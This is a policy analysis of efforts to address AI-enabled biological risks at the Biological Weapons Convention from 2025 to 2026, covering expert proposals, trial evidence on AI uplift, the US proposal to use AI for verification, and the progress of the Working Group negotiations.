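Otim's framework is the most ambitious. It would harmonise safety filters, risk-based access levels, "red-zone" definitions, guidelines on developers' responsibilities, and audit expectations. A red zone would presumably be a use that no system should assist. States would have to agree by consensus on where dangerous uses begin, which could take years, and the BWC has nobody to audit a developer. A group of regulators and companies could probably draft such a framework sooner. The treaty's members could then welcome it, as some wanted to do with the Tianjin guidelines.

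Zakaria's recommendation, by contrast, is already worded like diplomatic text. Assistance would be voluntary and would go to states "upon their request", so states seem unlikely to object. But it would take effect only once the mechanism had something to report, and it doesn't prioritize AI over other emerging technologies.

Nelson's request about codes of conduct also seemed modest, since it would add a few words to a voluntary paragraph. She argued that the Tianjin guidelines were excellent but written mainly for laboratory scientists, and that AI developers needed something similar for training and releasing biological models. But on 8 December the United States, which had supported endorsing the guidelines in 2022, told the Working Group that it could not accept a paragraph that endorsed them and mentioned no others. Adding AI professionals would have meant reopening a passage that delegates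 were already struggling to keep.

### A common list from American and Chinese experts

Another set of requests came from an unofficial dialogue organised by INHR, a non-governmental group with offices in Geneva and the United States, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The dialogue is mainly about the safety of military AI. Its participants, who include retired generals, diplomats and people from the private sector, come from 13 countries, among them China, Russia, India and the United States. In May 2024 it set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, the United States and online. During 2025 its members also met experts at the BWC in Geneva and at AI conferences in Geneva and Shanghai.

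The result was INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, an undated list of 20 measures. They cover both general AI models and models trained on biological data, and concentrate on harm that could have a global impact. Most concern national policy. For example, governments should:

- require safety evaluations for the most serious biological risks;
- develop the ability to test models themselves, without making dangerous material in a laboratory to prove a point;
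- consider when to limit public access to a model's weights, the learned values that let someone run it on their own computer;
- require manufacturers to screen DNA orders and check who their customers are;
- name an official contact point for AI and biological security.

Only recommendation 17 mentions the BWC. Under it, governments would strengthen the treaty by "considering the creation of a process or mechanism" to give states expert support on weapons risks from AI and other new technologies. This is much weaker than Nelson's proposal, because states had already decided in 2022 to develop such a mechanism. The remaining international proposals cover dialogue, contact points and information sharing, none of which requires the consensus of 189 countries.

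Fifteen organisations endorsed the document, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the United Services Institute of India. American and Chinese institutions can evidently agree that governments should test powerful models and screen DNA orders, though they do not speak for their governments. Members of the working group took part as individuals, and not all of them necessarily agreed with every recommendation. CNAS helped draft the text but has a policy of not endorsing such documents.

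The dialogue included private-sector professionals. Its endorsers included a British company, Ailurus Ltd, but no large AI developer, although several recommendations would apply directly to such firms. Delegates therefore heard about the leading models mostly from people outside the companies, who may know less about test results but have no product to protect.

### How well the evidence supports the warning

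The INHR/CNAS text warns of AI "significantly lowering barriers" to designing, making, acquiring and using biological weapons. The best direct test of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use large language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

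That measure was how many people completed the whole sequence, and it showed no significant difference. Four people in the group with AI succeeded (about 5.2%), compared with five in the group without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

Participants with a model did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as common with AI. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have somewhat lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

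The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists over a few weeks. It does not rule out that they gave useful help with particular steps. It also did not cover people with some training, the planning and purchasing that come before laboratory work, or newer models, and by late 2026 the models it tested were more than a year old. It provides very little evidence about biological design tools used by a skilled team, which was the subject of the November panel.

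AI developers' own safety classifications are more worrying, but the developers adopted them as a precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model. It had not concluded that the safeguards were definitely needed, but could no longer rule out that the model might help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a biological or similar weapon. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, although it acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

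These classifications are compatible with the trial, because a company that can't exclude a danger may sensibly add safeguards even if a later experiment finds no clear effect. A "High" rating shows how the developer chose to manage uncertainty, not how likely someone is to make a weapon. Diplomats can't readily check the ratings, because each company sets its own threshold, runs or commissions most of the tests and decides what to publish.

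By June 2026 the concern had shifted somewhat toward well-resourced groups. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help such groups, but it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This concern may matter more to the BWC than the debate about beginners, because the best-resourced groups include states. None of the speakers listed at the Geneva events could have explained such a judgment on a developer's behalf.

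The evidence therefore supports Nelson's request for an early, expert assessment better than it supports a claim that AI has already made biological weapons easy to produce. Uncertainty is a reason to commission the assessment, but proposals to restrict access need at least some evidence that a particular capability is dangerous and that the restriction would reduce the danger.

### Delegations that put access first

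Many governments see AI in biology mainly as something they need more of. In the science debate of August 2025, delegations interested in development emphasised the benefits of scientific cooperation and those concerned with security emphasised new threats, but Guthrie noticed that neither side criticised the other. Delegates also acknowledged that responsible innovation supports the right to peaceful uses under Article X, and wanted any arrangements to suit the varied conditions in which scientists work.

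The groups had taken some account of this view. The INHR/CNAS working group wanted to address serious risks without "unduly limiting" the technology, and Otim wanted his framework to include access for poorer regions from the start. Nelson's proposal on computing went furthest. Much of biology now requires chips that many laboratories can't afford, and she argued that access to secure computing would be the most effective way to spread the benefits. Donors would not have to ship hardware or release sensitive model weights.

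A government that has been refused export licences might be less enthusiastic about the INHR/CNAS suggestion that governments consider limiting access to some model weights. If researchers use a model over the internet, its provider can watch for misuse, but it can also raise the price, block a country or refuse an innocent request about a dangerous disease. A laboratory that has the weights on its own machines doesn't depend on anyone's continued permission. Some delegations would therefore see limits on weights as another export control, even if they applied only to models trained on large amounts of sensitive data.

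Both sides have a reasonable case, and they often have different tools in mind. Most biology models pose little risk, so restricting them would harm public health and add very little security. The case for controls is much stronger for the few models with clearly dangerous capabilities. A graded scale like RAND's could separate the two groups of models if countries without large AI industries trusted whoever assigned the grades. That is a good reason to include scientists from those countries in the mechanism when it first takes up AI.

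### What an outside adviser can do in Geneva

Biosecurity groups have no vote, but many delegations need the kind of help they offer. Before the 2022 review conference, several people and organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advice works. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) that by February 2026, normal changes of posting had left perhaps only a handful of national delegates who had been through that process. He thought the lack of experience showed in some of what delegates said.

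Outside specialists usually stay with a subject longer than a diplomat stays in Geneva. In September 2026 NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* argued that non-governmental organisations could explain technical developments in terms delegates could act on, train people from underrepresented regions and keep work going between meetings. NTI has an interest in saying so, but Guthrie's observations support the first two points. The 2025 briefings will need repeating before the 2027 conference, because some of the people who attended will have moved on.

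Working with UNIDIR and the secretariat probably helped too. A government that distrusts a Western think tank may still attend a UN briefing, especially one with speakers from SynBio Africa or Concordia AI. However, the UN bodies cannot campaign for a proposal. They can publish Nelson's recommendation as a panellist's view, but she or someone else has to persuade a government to adopt it.

Sponsored experts are in a better position than side-event speakers because they can advise their own country's diplomats during the negotiation. According to CBW Events, the secretariat's sponsorship programme brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August 2026 session, with money from Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the EU. There is no record of how many of them knew much about AI.

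More documents from outside would not necessarily help. In an August 2025 argument over who should take part in future talks on verification, Russia pointed out that non-governmental observers had submitted more written material to the session than the states parties had. Other delegations replied that outside experts should be able to join the discussions as well as submit documents. Both remarks suggest that written advice was plentiful, and a delegation with one person available was unlikely to read it all. No government had submitted a working paper on AI to the August 2026 session when it opened, nine months after Nelson's panel.

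## The American proposal to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Few people who follow the treaty expected this, because the United States had rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001 and had not spoken favourably of verification again until 2022. Trump's proposal to use AI to find out whether somebody was making a biological weapon was also separate from the concern that biosecurity groups had been raising, which was that AI might help somebody make one.

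### From one system to a suite of tools

The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Trump blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", a disputed claim, and warned that many countries were still doing dangerous research. He hoped the UN could play "a constructive role" in the project. He did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

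Trump called on "every nation to join us" in ending the development of biological weapons, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. American officials repeated the invitation that autumn in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In the general debate, the United States called the project a "U.S.-led AI verification initiative". On 22 October the United States (2025) urged all countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. The proposal now involved several tools instead of a single system, and verification was one of three purposes. The Americans did not put the idea into a resolution. To reduce costs, they introduced none of their own that year, not even the one on treaty compliance that they normally propose every three years.

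Officials gave more detail in Geneva in December. The American mission briefed several delegations just before the Working Group met, and on 15 December it held a side event during the annual Meeting of States Parties. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, listed ways in which AI could strengthen the treaty and "possibly support eventual verification measures":

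- improving the annual confidence-building reports and helping states fill them in;
- flagging research that might be a problem;
- monitoring supply chains, detecting an attack early and tracing who was responsible;
- screening DNA orders more effectively.

DiNanno returned to verification in his last paragraph, this time without mentioning AI. Speakers from the Departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy talked mostly about general uses of AI, such as developing drugs and tracking pandemics. A writer for The Trench who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years could recall only three earlier visits by American officials this senior, and those officials had all addressed the formal meeting.

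Nothing concrete seems to have followed. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the December 2025 session. In March 2026, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI study (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), found that AI-enabled verification had not gone beyond exploratory discussion at the BWC. Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session do not mention the American proposal. None of these accounts includes a list of participating countries, a technical design, a budget or a trial, although American agencies may have done more in private.

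### Did the proposal help people worried about AI risk?

Reducing the risks of AI and using it to check compliance with the treaty require different things from governments, and a government could do either without the other. A government might reduce the risk from a biological design tool by testing it, limiting access to it or making DNA manufacturers screen their orders. Using AI to check compliance would require states to agree on what data to share and who may act when the software finds something suspicious.

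*Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the United States' flyer for the side event, lists three discussion questions: what AI is, how it can help combat biological weapons, and what this means for the treaty. None of them is about whether AI might add to the threat. Using AI against biological weapons and guarding against AI's own risks do overlap in places, since the DNA screening on DiNanno's list is also a safeguard against AI-generated designs.

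NTI welcomed a head of state making biological weapons a priority and noted that rapid technological advances could make these weapons more harmful. Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that states should spend less time analysing the details and use the political opening.

There is little sign that the speech displaced work on AI risk elsewhere. UNIDIR held its briefings on design tools and frontier models in the following months, and Meyer opened the August 2026 session by talking about AI-designed viruses. There is also no sign that the speech helped this work, as no delegation is known to have proposed wording on AI risk because of it. It is more plausible that the speech displaced work on AI risk by the United States itself. Many of the companies that build the most capable models are American, so the US government is unusually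 well placed to explain their dangers to other states, but its most senior visitor to the BWC in years came to Geneva mainly to talk about AI's uses.

### What the software could do

The most realistic use of AI at the BWC is to organize and check states' confidence-building reports. States submit them as scanned forms, electronic templates and free text, which makes them hard to compare across years or countries. According to Smith and colleagues, a large language model could extract the laboratories, activities and laws mentioned in each report and put them into a consistent format. It could then flag inconsistencies, such as a laboratory that appears in one year's report but not the next. A government could run this check on its own report before submitting it, without anyone else's agreement.

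A more ambitious system would compare the reports with satellite images, scientific papers and other public information. Suppose a country declares no high-security laboratory, but its scientists publish work that normally requires one. The software could flag this to an analyst, who would look for an innocent explanation. Nuclear specialists are already exploring machine learning to help analyse information from safeguards, the checks on civilian nuclear material.

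Both versions depend on reports that many states do not submit. Of the 189 states parties, 136 submitted at least one between 2020 and mid-2025, but only 60 did so every year, and 35 had not submitted any since the practice began in 1987. Smith and colleagues attribute these gaps more to staff shortages and turnover than to political resistance. If they are right, software that helps officials complete the reports may benefit the treaty more than software that looks for violations.

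Most of their study is about this kind of practical help. Laboratories and export authorities already use AI, and they suggest that a government could train a closed model on its own licensing rules to sort export applications. The model would have to stay inside the government because outsiders might feed it misleading data. The study also covers distributed ledgers, which are shared records that are hard to alter without leaving a trace. A ledger can show that nobody has changed a document since a state filed it, but not that the document was true. Smith and colleagues also want states to treat digital tools and training as part of their cooperation under Article X, much as Nelson proposed for computing power.

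### Why biology is hard to check

Nuclear inspectors can compare the amount of uranium a country should have with the amount they find, but this method works poorly for biology because organisms multiply. A state could destroy a large stock of bacteria before a visit and regrow it from a small vial, so a matching inventory proves very little. An article published by IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, mentions the limits of this sort of accounting and the difficulty of judging the wide range of dual-use facilities. It considers routine inspections possible in principle, but only after much more technical work, and questions how much states would be willing to pay.

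Most of the equipment for making biological weapons also has peaceful uses. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a freeze-dryer can preserve both. At the research stage, peaceful and weapons work may look the same. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, a paper from INSS at the US National Defense University, asks how anyone would distinguish peaceful research from building the capacity to make weapons. The scientists who met in Trieste in 2024 doubted that AI could determine intent, and analyzing the same ambiguous evidence faster would not make intent clearer.

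### How an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Even a very good system would have trouble with rare violations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 10,000 biological laboratories and ten of them hide weapons work. The system flags 90% of the guilty laboratories and only 1% of the innocent ones.

| Invented example | Laboratories | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding weapons work | 10 | 9 |
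| Innocent | 9,990 | About 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 109 |

The system correctly classifies 99% of the laboratories, but only 9 of its 109 flags, or about 8%, point to a real violation. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. Innocent laboratories are so numerous that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are violations.

If a second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about eight real cases and one false alarm would remain. But a second program reading the same documents would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Inspectors on site could provide more independent evidence, so AI screening would be most useful to a treaty that already had inspections, which the BWC does not.

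Lentzos, who had co-written the 2022 commentary on AI-generated toxic molecules, made a similar point to the First Committee in October 2025. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, which a Pace University student delivered for her, Lentzos (2025) accepted that AI could help detect anomalies and analyse public information, but she thought verification also needed declarations, consultations between governments and, when necessary, visits. She wanted states to decide what verification should achieve before choosing the tools.

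False alarms could also do political damage. Russia has repeatedly used BWC meetings to accuse the United States and Ukraine over biological laboratories. If states had agreed to trust an AI system, a government could present one of the system's false alarms as proof of a violation.

### Guthrie's two questions

On 8 December 2025, in CBW Events, Guthrie raised two problems with a system that countries would share. He first asked whether its training data might include classified national information, which could then leak. Intelligence agencies may hold some of the best evidence about hidden programmes, so leaving it out could make the system less effective, but few agencies would put their secrets into software that rival governments could use.

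He also asked whether states would trust a system if nobody could see how it reached its results. A government accused of breaking the treaty would want to know why, and it couldn't check or dispute an answer like "the model found a pattern".

American officials do not appear to have answered either question in public. At the side event a week later, an NGO representative asked how anyone could prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked and maintain confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped the questions. The Energy Department's scientific adviser had come closest to addressing them in his talk, when he stressed that data quality was critical and that new tools would have to remain reliable.

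Partial solutions exist. Smith and colleagues note that other sectors use encryption methods that let people compare data without revealing all of it. These methods could protect a company's secrets, but would be less help with an intelligence report whose source an agency wants to hide. Designers could also make the software show the documents behind each flag, so an analyst could check them without understanding the model's internal calculations.

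The BWC has no body that could assess an AI system's findings and no agreed procedure for resolving disputes about them. Smith and colleagues warn that, without shared standards, using AI to judge compliance could deepen disagreements between states. The lack of these arrangements seems a more serious obstacle than the technology, since better models would not remove it.

### Other governments and the words "legally-binding"

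Other governments said little in public. The December reports by CBW Events and The Trench's account contain no Russian or Chinese response to the proposal. Russia blocked substantive discussion at the Meeting of States Parties on the day of the side event, but this was hardly a response to the proposal, since Russia had raised the same procedural objections in the two previous years. One person who attended the American briefing before the session told The Trench that the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked any substance.

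In a policy paper of 27 November 2025, China restated its call for negotiations on a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. A protocol would create the duties first, and states could then choose tools to check them, whereas Trump had started by proposing a tool.

On 17 August 2026 the American delegation raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the Working Group's text on verification, according to CBW Events, which does not report what the questions were. They may not have amounted to an objection. They are compatible with Trump's proposal, because a government can offer others an AI system without accepting any new obligation itself. But a voluntary system would receive only the information governments chose to supply, and a state with something to hide would have the least reason to take part.

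India suggested adding that any verification arrangements should apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". A system that one country designed and led would probably have difficulty meeting that standard unless other governments could examine and run it themselves.

By the end of that week, delegates had provisionally agreed on nearly all the text about what future verification talks might cover, after the Dutch facilitator of a small group proposed a compromise based on the wording of Article I. The talks would take place in a new working group on compliance and verification, if the 2027 Review Conference creates one. The United States could submit its proposal there with the technical details it has so far left out. Nelson's proposed exercise with simulated violations would be a cheap first test. The organisers would know the right answers, so they could count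 the false alarms.

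## The negotiations from August 2025 to the eve of the final session

By August 2025 the states parties had a draft text. Over the following year they spent four sessions and 25 working days on it and its later versions, and provisionally agreed on most of the wording. They spent most of that time on sanctions, money and the power of one state to block the rest, and very little on AI. A dispute over any of those three issues could keep the science mechanism from starting.

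### August 2025: ahead of schedule

Two weeks before the Sixth Session, which ran from 11 to 22 August, Meyer sent delegations a "rolling text", a draft he would keep revising as they commented. It left out the two mechanisms, which he was handling separately. According to CBW Events, delegates kept finishing topics early. When Meyer asked them on the first Friday what mattered most to them, the most common answer was getting the two mechanisms started.

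Delegations argued more about the cooperation mechanism than about the science one. Some wanted to finance its fund from states' regular contributions, and others wanted voluntary donations. Some thought a country receiving help should pay part of the cost so that it would look after the project. Others replied that even a small charge would keep poor countries out. Delegates also returned to the old question of whether the annual meeting could take decisions. One asked why they could decide only once every five years when the same people met annually, often in the same room.

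Guthrie thought this session was probably the last useful chance to call a Special Conference before 2027. States did not call one, so the Tenth Review Conference became the earliest realistic opportunity to create the science mechanism.

### How a trade dispute can hold up advice on AI

Many governments expect Article X to give them access to the peaceful uses of biology in return for giving up biological weapons and accepting controls on dangerous biology. Agreement to work on a cooperation mechanism was key to reaching consensus in 2022, and CBW Events reports that neither this mechanism nor the proposed science body is now likely to pass without the other. A government that mainly wants laboratories and training has little reason to approve the science body first, because it would lose its leverage over the states that want scientific advice.

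Sanctions come up in the talks on the cooperation mechanism. Some delegations argue that economic sanctions, which BWC documents call "unilateral coercive measures", are incompatible with Article X, as are refusals to license exports for peaceful work. They want the text to address both, but exporting countries resist. Until this dispute is resolved, the part of the report on cooperation stays open. States accept or reject the report as a whole, so the science mechanism is delayed too, even if nobody objects to its rules. A dispute over export licences for equipment such as fermenters could therefore delay an expert study of AI-designed genomes.

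Separating the science body from the cooperation mechanism would not necessarily be quicker. The mechanism gives governments with no particular interest in AI a reason to accept a science body, and without the mechanism some might well oppose one.

### December 2025: twenty pages in a week

The Seventh Session, from 8 to 12 December, was supposed to finish the negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned delegates that failure would probably delay any action until 2028 at the earliest. Meyer had cut the draft to 29 pages. He allowed no general statements and took the group through the text paragraph by paragraph.

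The first three pages were mostly factual, and the group got through them quickly. It had reached page 8 by Tuesday night, but on Wednesday it covered only about a page and a half in six hours. Delegates argued over whether to write "may" or "should". Russia wanted to add the label "voluntary" to activities that states merely "encourage", to separate them clearly from duties, while western European delegations thought the word unnecessary. Even with two evening meetings, the group had only just started page 21 when the session closed on Friday, with about half the text agreed.

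To speed up the negotiations, Meyer sent delegations away to write a joint version when they disagreed, and sometimes dropped the paragraph if they couldn't. At Canada's suggestion, he also began rejecting any amendment that only one delegation supported, and told the room that consensus was not a veto. This could stop a single state from adding words to the draft, but that state could still refuse the finished report.

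Delegates spent almost all of Friday on the cooperation mechanism. The read-through appears to have ended before it reached the annex on the science mechanism, so the link between the two mechanisms had already kept delegates from discussing the science text in that read-through.

One Iranian proposal that week could have limited what a science body might say about AI. Iran argued that new developments in biology with a significant chemical aspect belonged under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Guthrie pointed out that if members of the chemical treaty likewise left research with both aspects to the biological one, neither treaty would cover it. AI models that design toxins are one example.

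The annual Meeting of States Parties opened the following Monday, 15 December, and closed the same day. As in the two previous years, Russia objected to the terms on which observers could take part. The chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the meeting for consultations, which were meant to take 20 minutes but lasted 90. She then announced that the meeting would deal only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. South Africa, speaking for the African members, warned that the lack of discussion could reduce confidence in the treaty. Delegations submitted their statements in writing instead of reading them out, and the meeting's report lists 44 working papers. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* describes the meeting as largely deadlocked over procedure.

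The UN had already paid for the room and interpreters, so Meyer used the remaining days for informal talks on the draft. Belgium complained that its experts had gone home. Meyer suggested they follow the talks online, but Russia blocked the broadcast because they were informal.

### February 2026: an extra week

States had added the Eighth Session, from 9 to 13 February, to keep up momentum, using days taken from the session planned for August. Meyer limited delegations to three minutes for a first comment on a paragraph and two for a second. The share of the draft with formal or informal agreement rose from about 60% to 75% that week, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

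Delegates spent part of every day from Monday to Thursday on four related paragraphs, which were partly about offers of help. Governments that had worked hard to put together an offer wanted the text to mention it, while others wanted a short general phrase. Husham Ahmed of Pakistan eventually found wording that he said left everyone "equally unhappy". Delegates also settled the dispute over cost-sharing, which had been one of the most divisive in August, after an Indian diplomat consulted the delegations involved.

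Delegates did not settle how much influence donors should have. Under one proposal, a state that gave more than 10% of the cooperation fund's annual target could observe the fund's small steering body. Donors that are not states parties, such as the EU, would have to give more than 20%. Some delegates thought this gave funders too much influence, and others doubted that donors would pay without it. Russia repeated its objection to observers speaking at BWC meetings.

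The powers of the annual meeting were even harder to settle. Delegates asked what would happen if a Review Conference could not agree on a task that the mechanisms depended on. The mechanisms might stall for five years, or the next annual meeting might take over the task. The 2017 annual meeting had done so, adopting a programme of work after the Eighth Review Conference failed to agree on one in 2016. With such a fallback, an annual meeting could still approve an AI topic if the 2027 conference failed to do so. But some delegations wanted only Review Conferences to have these powers.

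Meyer ended the week by warning that the remaining issues might be the most difficult. He said delegations already understood one another on most of them and now had to make political choices.

### August 2026: small groups behind closed doors

Meyer held informal consultations roughly once a month before the Ninth Session, which ran from 17 to 21 August. A week before it began, Russian and Iranian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, including the BWC.

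On the first day, delegations reopened wording they had accepted informally, and Meyer sent everyone home early to think about whether they wanted to be serious. On Tuesday he took sanctions off the plenary agenda, as he had already done with consensus and the annual meeting. Delegates also had to work out whether a 2011 request for information "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. The versions in the other five official languages showed that it meant every two years.

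On Wednesday Meyer moved most of the work into small groups. India and Norway led the group on sanctions and export controls, where the facilitator saw only "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". The two countries got agreement on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, except for one of its two sub-paragraphs, by rewording it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had accepted. The result is useful, although mostly a restatement of that old compromise.

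Peru's facilitator completed the section on confidence-building measures after Iran and the United States both asked for more time. The group on the cooperation fund split a disputed paragraph in two but reached no consensus.

### The viruses Meyer had in mind

At the start of that session, Meyer had made the clearest mention of AI in a year of formal talks. He referred to AI-designed viruses and warned that technical capabilities might advance faster than states' ability to understand and govern them. He said that closing this gap was why the group's work mattered. He then asked delegations for concrete wording, and the meeting turned to the draft.

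CBW Events records no response from any delegation and no other remark about AI in the formal proceedings of the four sessions. Its reports are summaries, so they could have left out a passing reference.

Meyer does not appear to have named a study, but he very probably meant one that *Science* published on 6 August, eleven days before he spoke. Guthrie's summary of the remark, which refers to viruses "not previously seen in nature", closely matches the news coverage, including the headline *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* (Kovac, 2026) and the wording of *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026).

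The researchers, from Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute, used two biological design tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which work much like language models but predict genetic sequences instead of words. They used the tools to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and filtered thousands of candidates down to nearly 300. They built 285 of these, and 16, or about 6%, produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than a well-known natural phage, and a mixture of them worked on bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage.

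These viruses do not infect people. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, stressed that the researchers had made them only to combat bacteria such as *E. coli*. The study is good evidence that AI can design a small, working viral genome, at least if scientists are prepared to build many designs that fail. It does not show that AI can design a virus that would spread between people. The researchers said their work might lead to larger and more complex genomes.

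In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring manufacturers to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. Any government could pass such a law without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.

Specialists already knew of the research. The Day After AI's *Stanford AI Designs 16 Functional Viruses from 302 Synthetic Genomes* notes that the team had posted an early version in September 2025. Delegates had since held two full sessions, and Guthrie's reports on them do not mention the research. A working science mechanism could have sent governments a short assessment in that time.

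### Three governments and their reasons

The great majority of delegations supported the direction of the draft. CBW Events identifies Russia and Iran as the two that had objected in recent sessions, and the United States was also the only one to oppose some wording in August 2026.

Russia's objections were mostly about who may act and under what rules. It wanted to limit observers and to keep help after a biological attack separate from ordinary cooperation under Article X. It also objected to naming the UN disarmament office as the home of the cooperation fund, because the treaty might one day have an organisation of its own. Other delegations replied that such an organisation was at least a decade away. In December 2025 Russia spoke more often than anyone else, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or wanted to delay until time ran out. Its working papers on both mechanisms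 suggest some interest in the result. But in February, after months of negotiation, it called the discussion a "first reading", which made delay a more plausible explanation.

Iran wanted the group to treat every part of its mandate equally. Equal treatment is hard to define. Nobody has suggested, for instance, that confidence-building needs its own working group, as verification does. Iran had cited sanctions when it rejected most of the 2022 package. Guthrie criticised Iran for repeatedly proposing amendments in December that no other delegation had supported in earlier debates.

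The United States did not oppose the package as a whole. It had supported the Tianjin guidelines for scientists in 2022 but, after a change of government in Washington, wanted the reference to them deleted. Rivalry with China, which wanted to keep the reference, may also have contributed. The United States also resisted wording on geographical and gender balance among the experts, probably because the Trump administration opposes diversity policies at home, though Guthrie does not report an explanation.

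The United States was the only country to resist letting donors outside the treaty contribute to the cooperation fund, and it did not make its concerns clear. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. A smaller fund would make the cooperation mechanism less attractive to the countries that want it most, and so weaken the bargain that supports the science mechanism.

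### Five working days left

The Tenth Session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, is the last under the group's mandate. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists two three-hour meetings a day, 30 hours in all, and places the session back in the Tempus Building, a temporary structure. Guthrie thought the small rooms near the August venue had made the group talks more effective than they would have been in the Tempus Building.

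Facilitators planned to keep consulting during the autumn. The figures that CBW Events and its earlier reports give for the draft look encouraging, though they do not all count the same thing:

| Date | Share of the draft agreed | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Formal |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Formal or informal |
| 13 February 2026 | About 75% | Formal or informal |
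| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Formal |
| End of August 2026 | 93.5% | Formal or informal |

The percentages measure the amount of text, which is a poor guide to how close the states are to agreement. A state could refuse the whole report over the two words "by consensus". The remaining 6.5% includes most of the questions that delegations have put off because they are difficult.

Money could also still be a problem. In August 2025, estimates put the cost of the first round of measures at two to three times the current budget, or roughly US$4–6 million a year. A new working group on verification would account for about $600,000 of that, not counting extra staff. Newer totals do not seem to be public, and in February 2026 delegates agreed on a paragraph about enlarging the secretariat but left the number of posts blank. Many states parties pay less than $1,000 a year, so tripling the budget would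 add less than $2,000 to what each of them pays if their shares stayed the same. The bigger obstacle is that many governments refuse any increase in what they pay to international bodies, and several delegations were already having trouble getting approval at home.

Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, spoke on the last afternoon of the August session, his last working day in Geneva. He was still optimistic, but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". States would then be back in 2021 rather than 2022, he said, because they would not repeat the effort. He had a personal stake in the process, but his warning is consistent with the rules, under which everything agreed so far is provisional.

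Even if the group adopts its report in December, the 2027 Review Conference still has to approve the measures by consensus and could reopen the text. The annual meeting on 14–16 December has to set the conference's dates, which even purely procedural annual meetings have done. States would also need a special arrangement for choosing the first experts, because under a plan discussed in February, the science mechanism's chair would draw up a list of committee members before the conference, when the mechanism would not yet exist or have a chair. Unless states solve this in advance, the first study, on AI or any other subject, could start late.

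If the group fails, Guthrie finds it hard to see what the 2027 conference could produce, since many states would not want to pay for four more years of talks. Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, might be a better framework for this work. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so states could set up scientific advice under it without a matching cooperation mechanism. But that advice would mainly support investigations of alleged attacks, leaving little room to study an AI model before anyone has used a weapon.

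Supporters could also take the agreed parts of the draft to the Review Conference themselves, much as Canada and the Netherlands brought their own draft decision in 2022. They would still need Russia, Iran and the United States not to object.

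## Arguments over whether the treaty's meetings are the right place to raise AI risk

The Biological Weapons Convention was one of several places to raise AI risk. Between 2023 and 2026, people worried about AI and biology also briefed national governments, worked with AI companies and contributed to international reports on AI. The case for raising the issue at the treaty's meetings in Geneva as well rests on four claims: nearly every country belongs to the treaty, its meetings reach governments that AI summits leave out, its ban already covers AI-designed biological weapons, and its members have a duty to review new science. All four are broadly true, but each is open to a reasonable objection.

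### Many members, few that build the models

The few countries that have not joined the BWC include Egypt, Syria and Israel, according to Fakti.bg's *The New Danger*. Broad membership is valuable because the relevant biology is now widespread. As INSS points out, governments drafted the treaties with state programmes in mind, but universities, start-ups and contract laboratories can now also do advanced work. If only some countries make DNA manufacturers screen their orders, a customer can look for a supplier in a country that does not.

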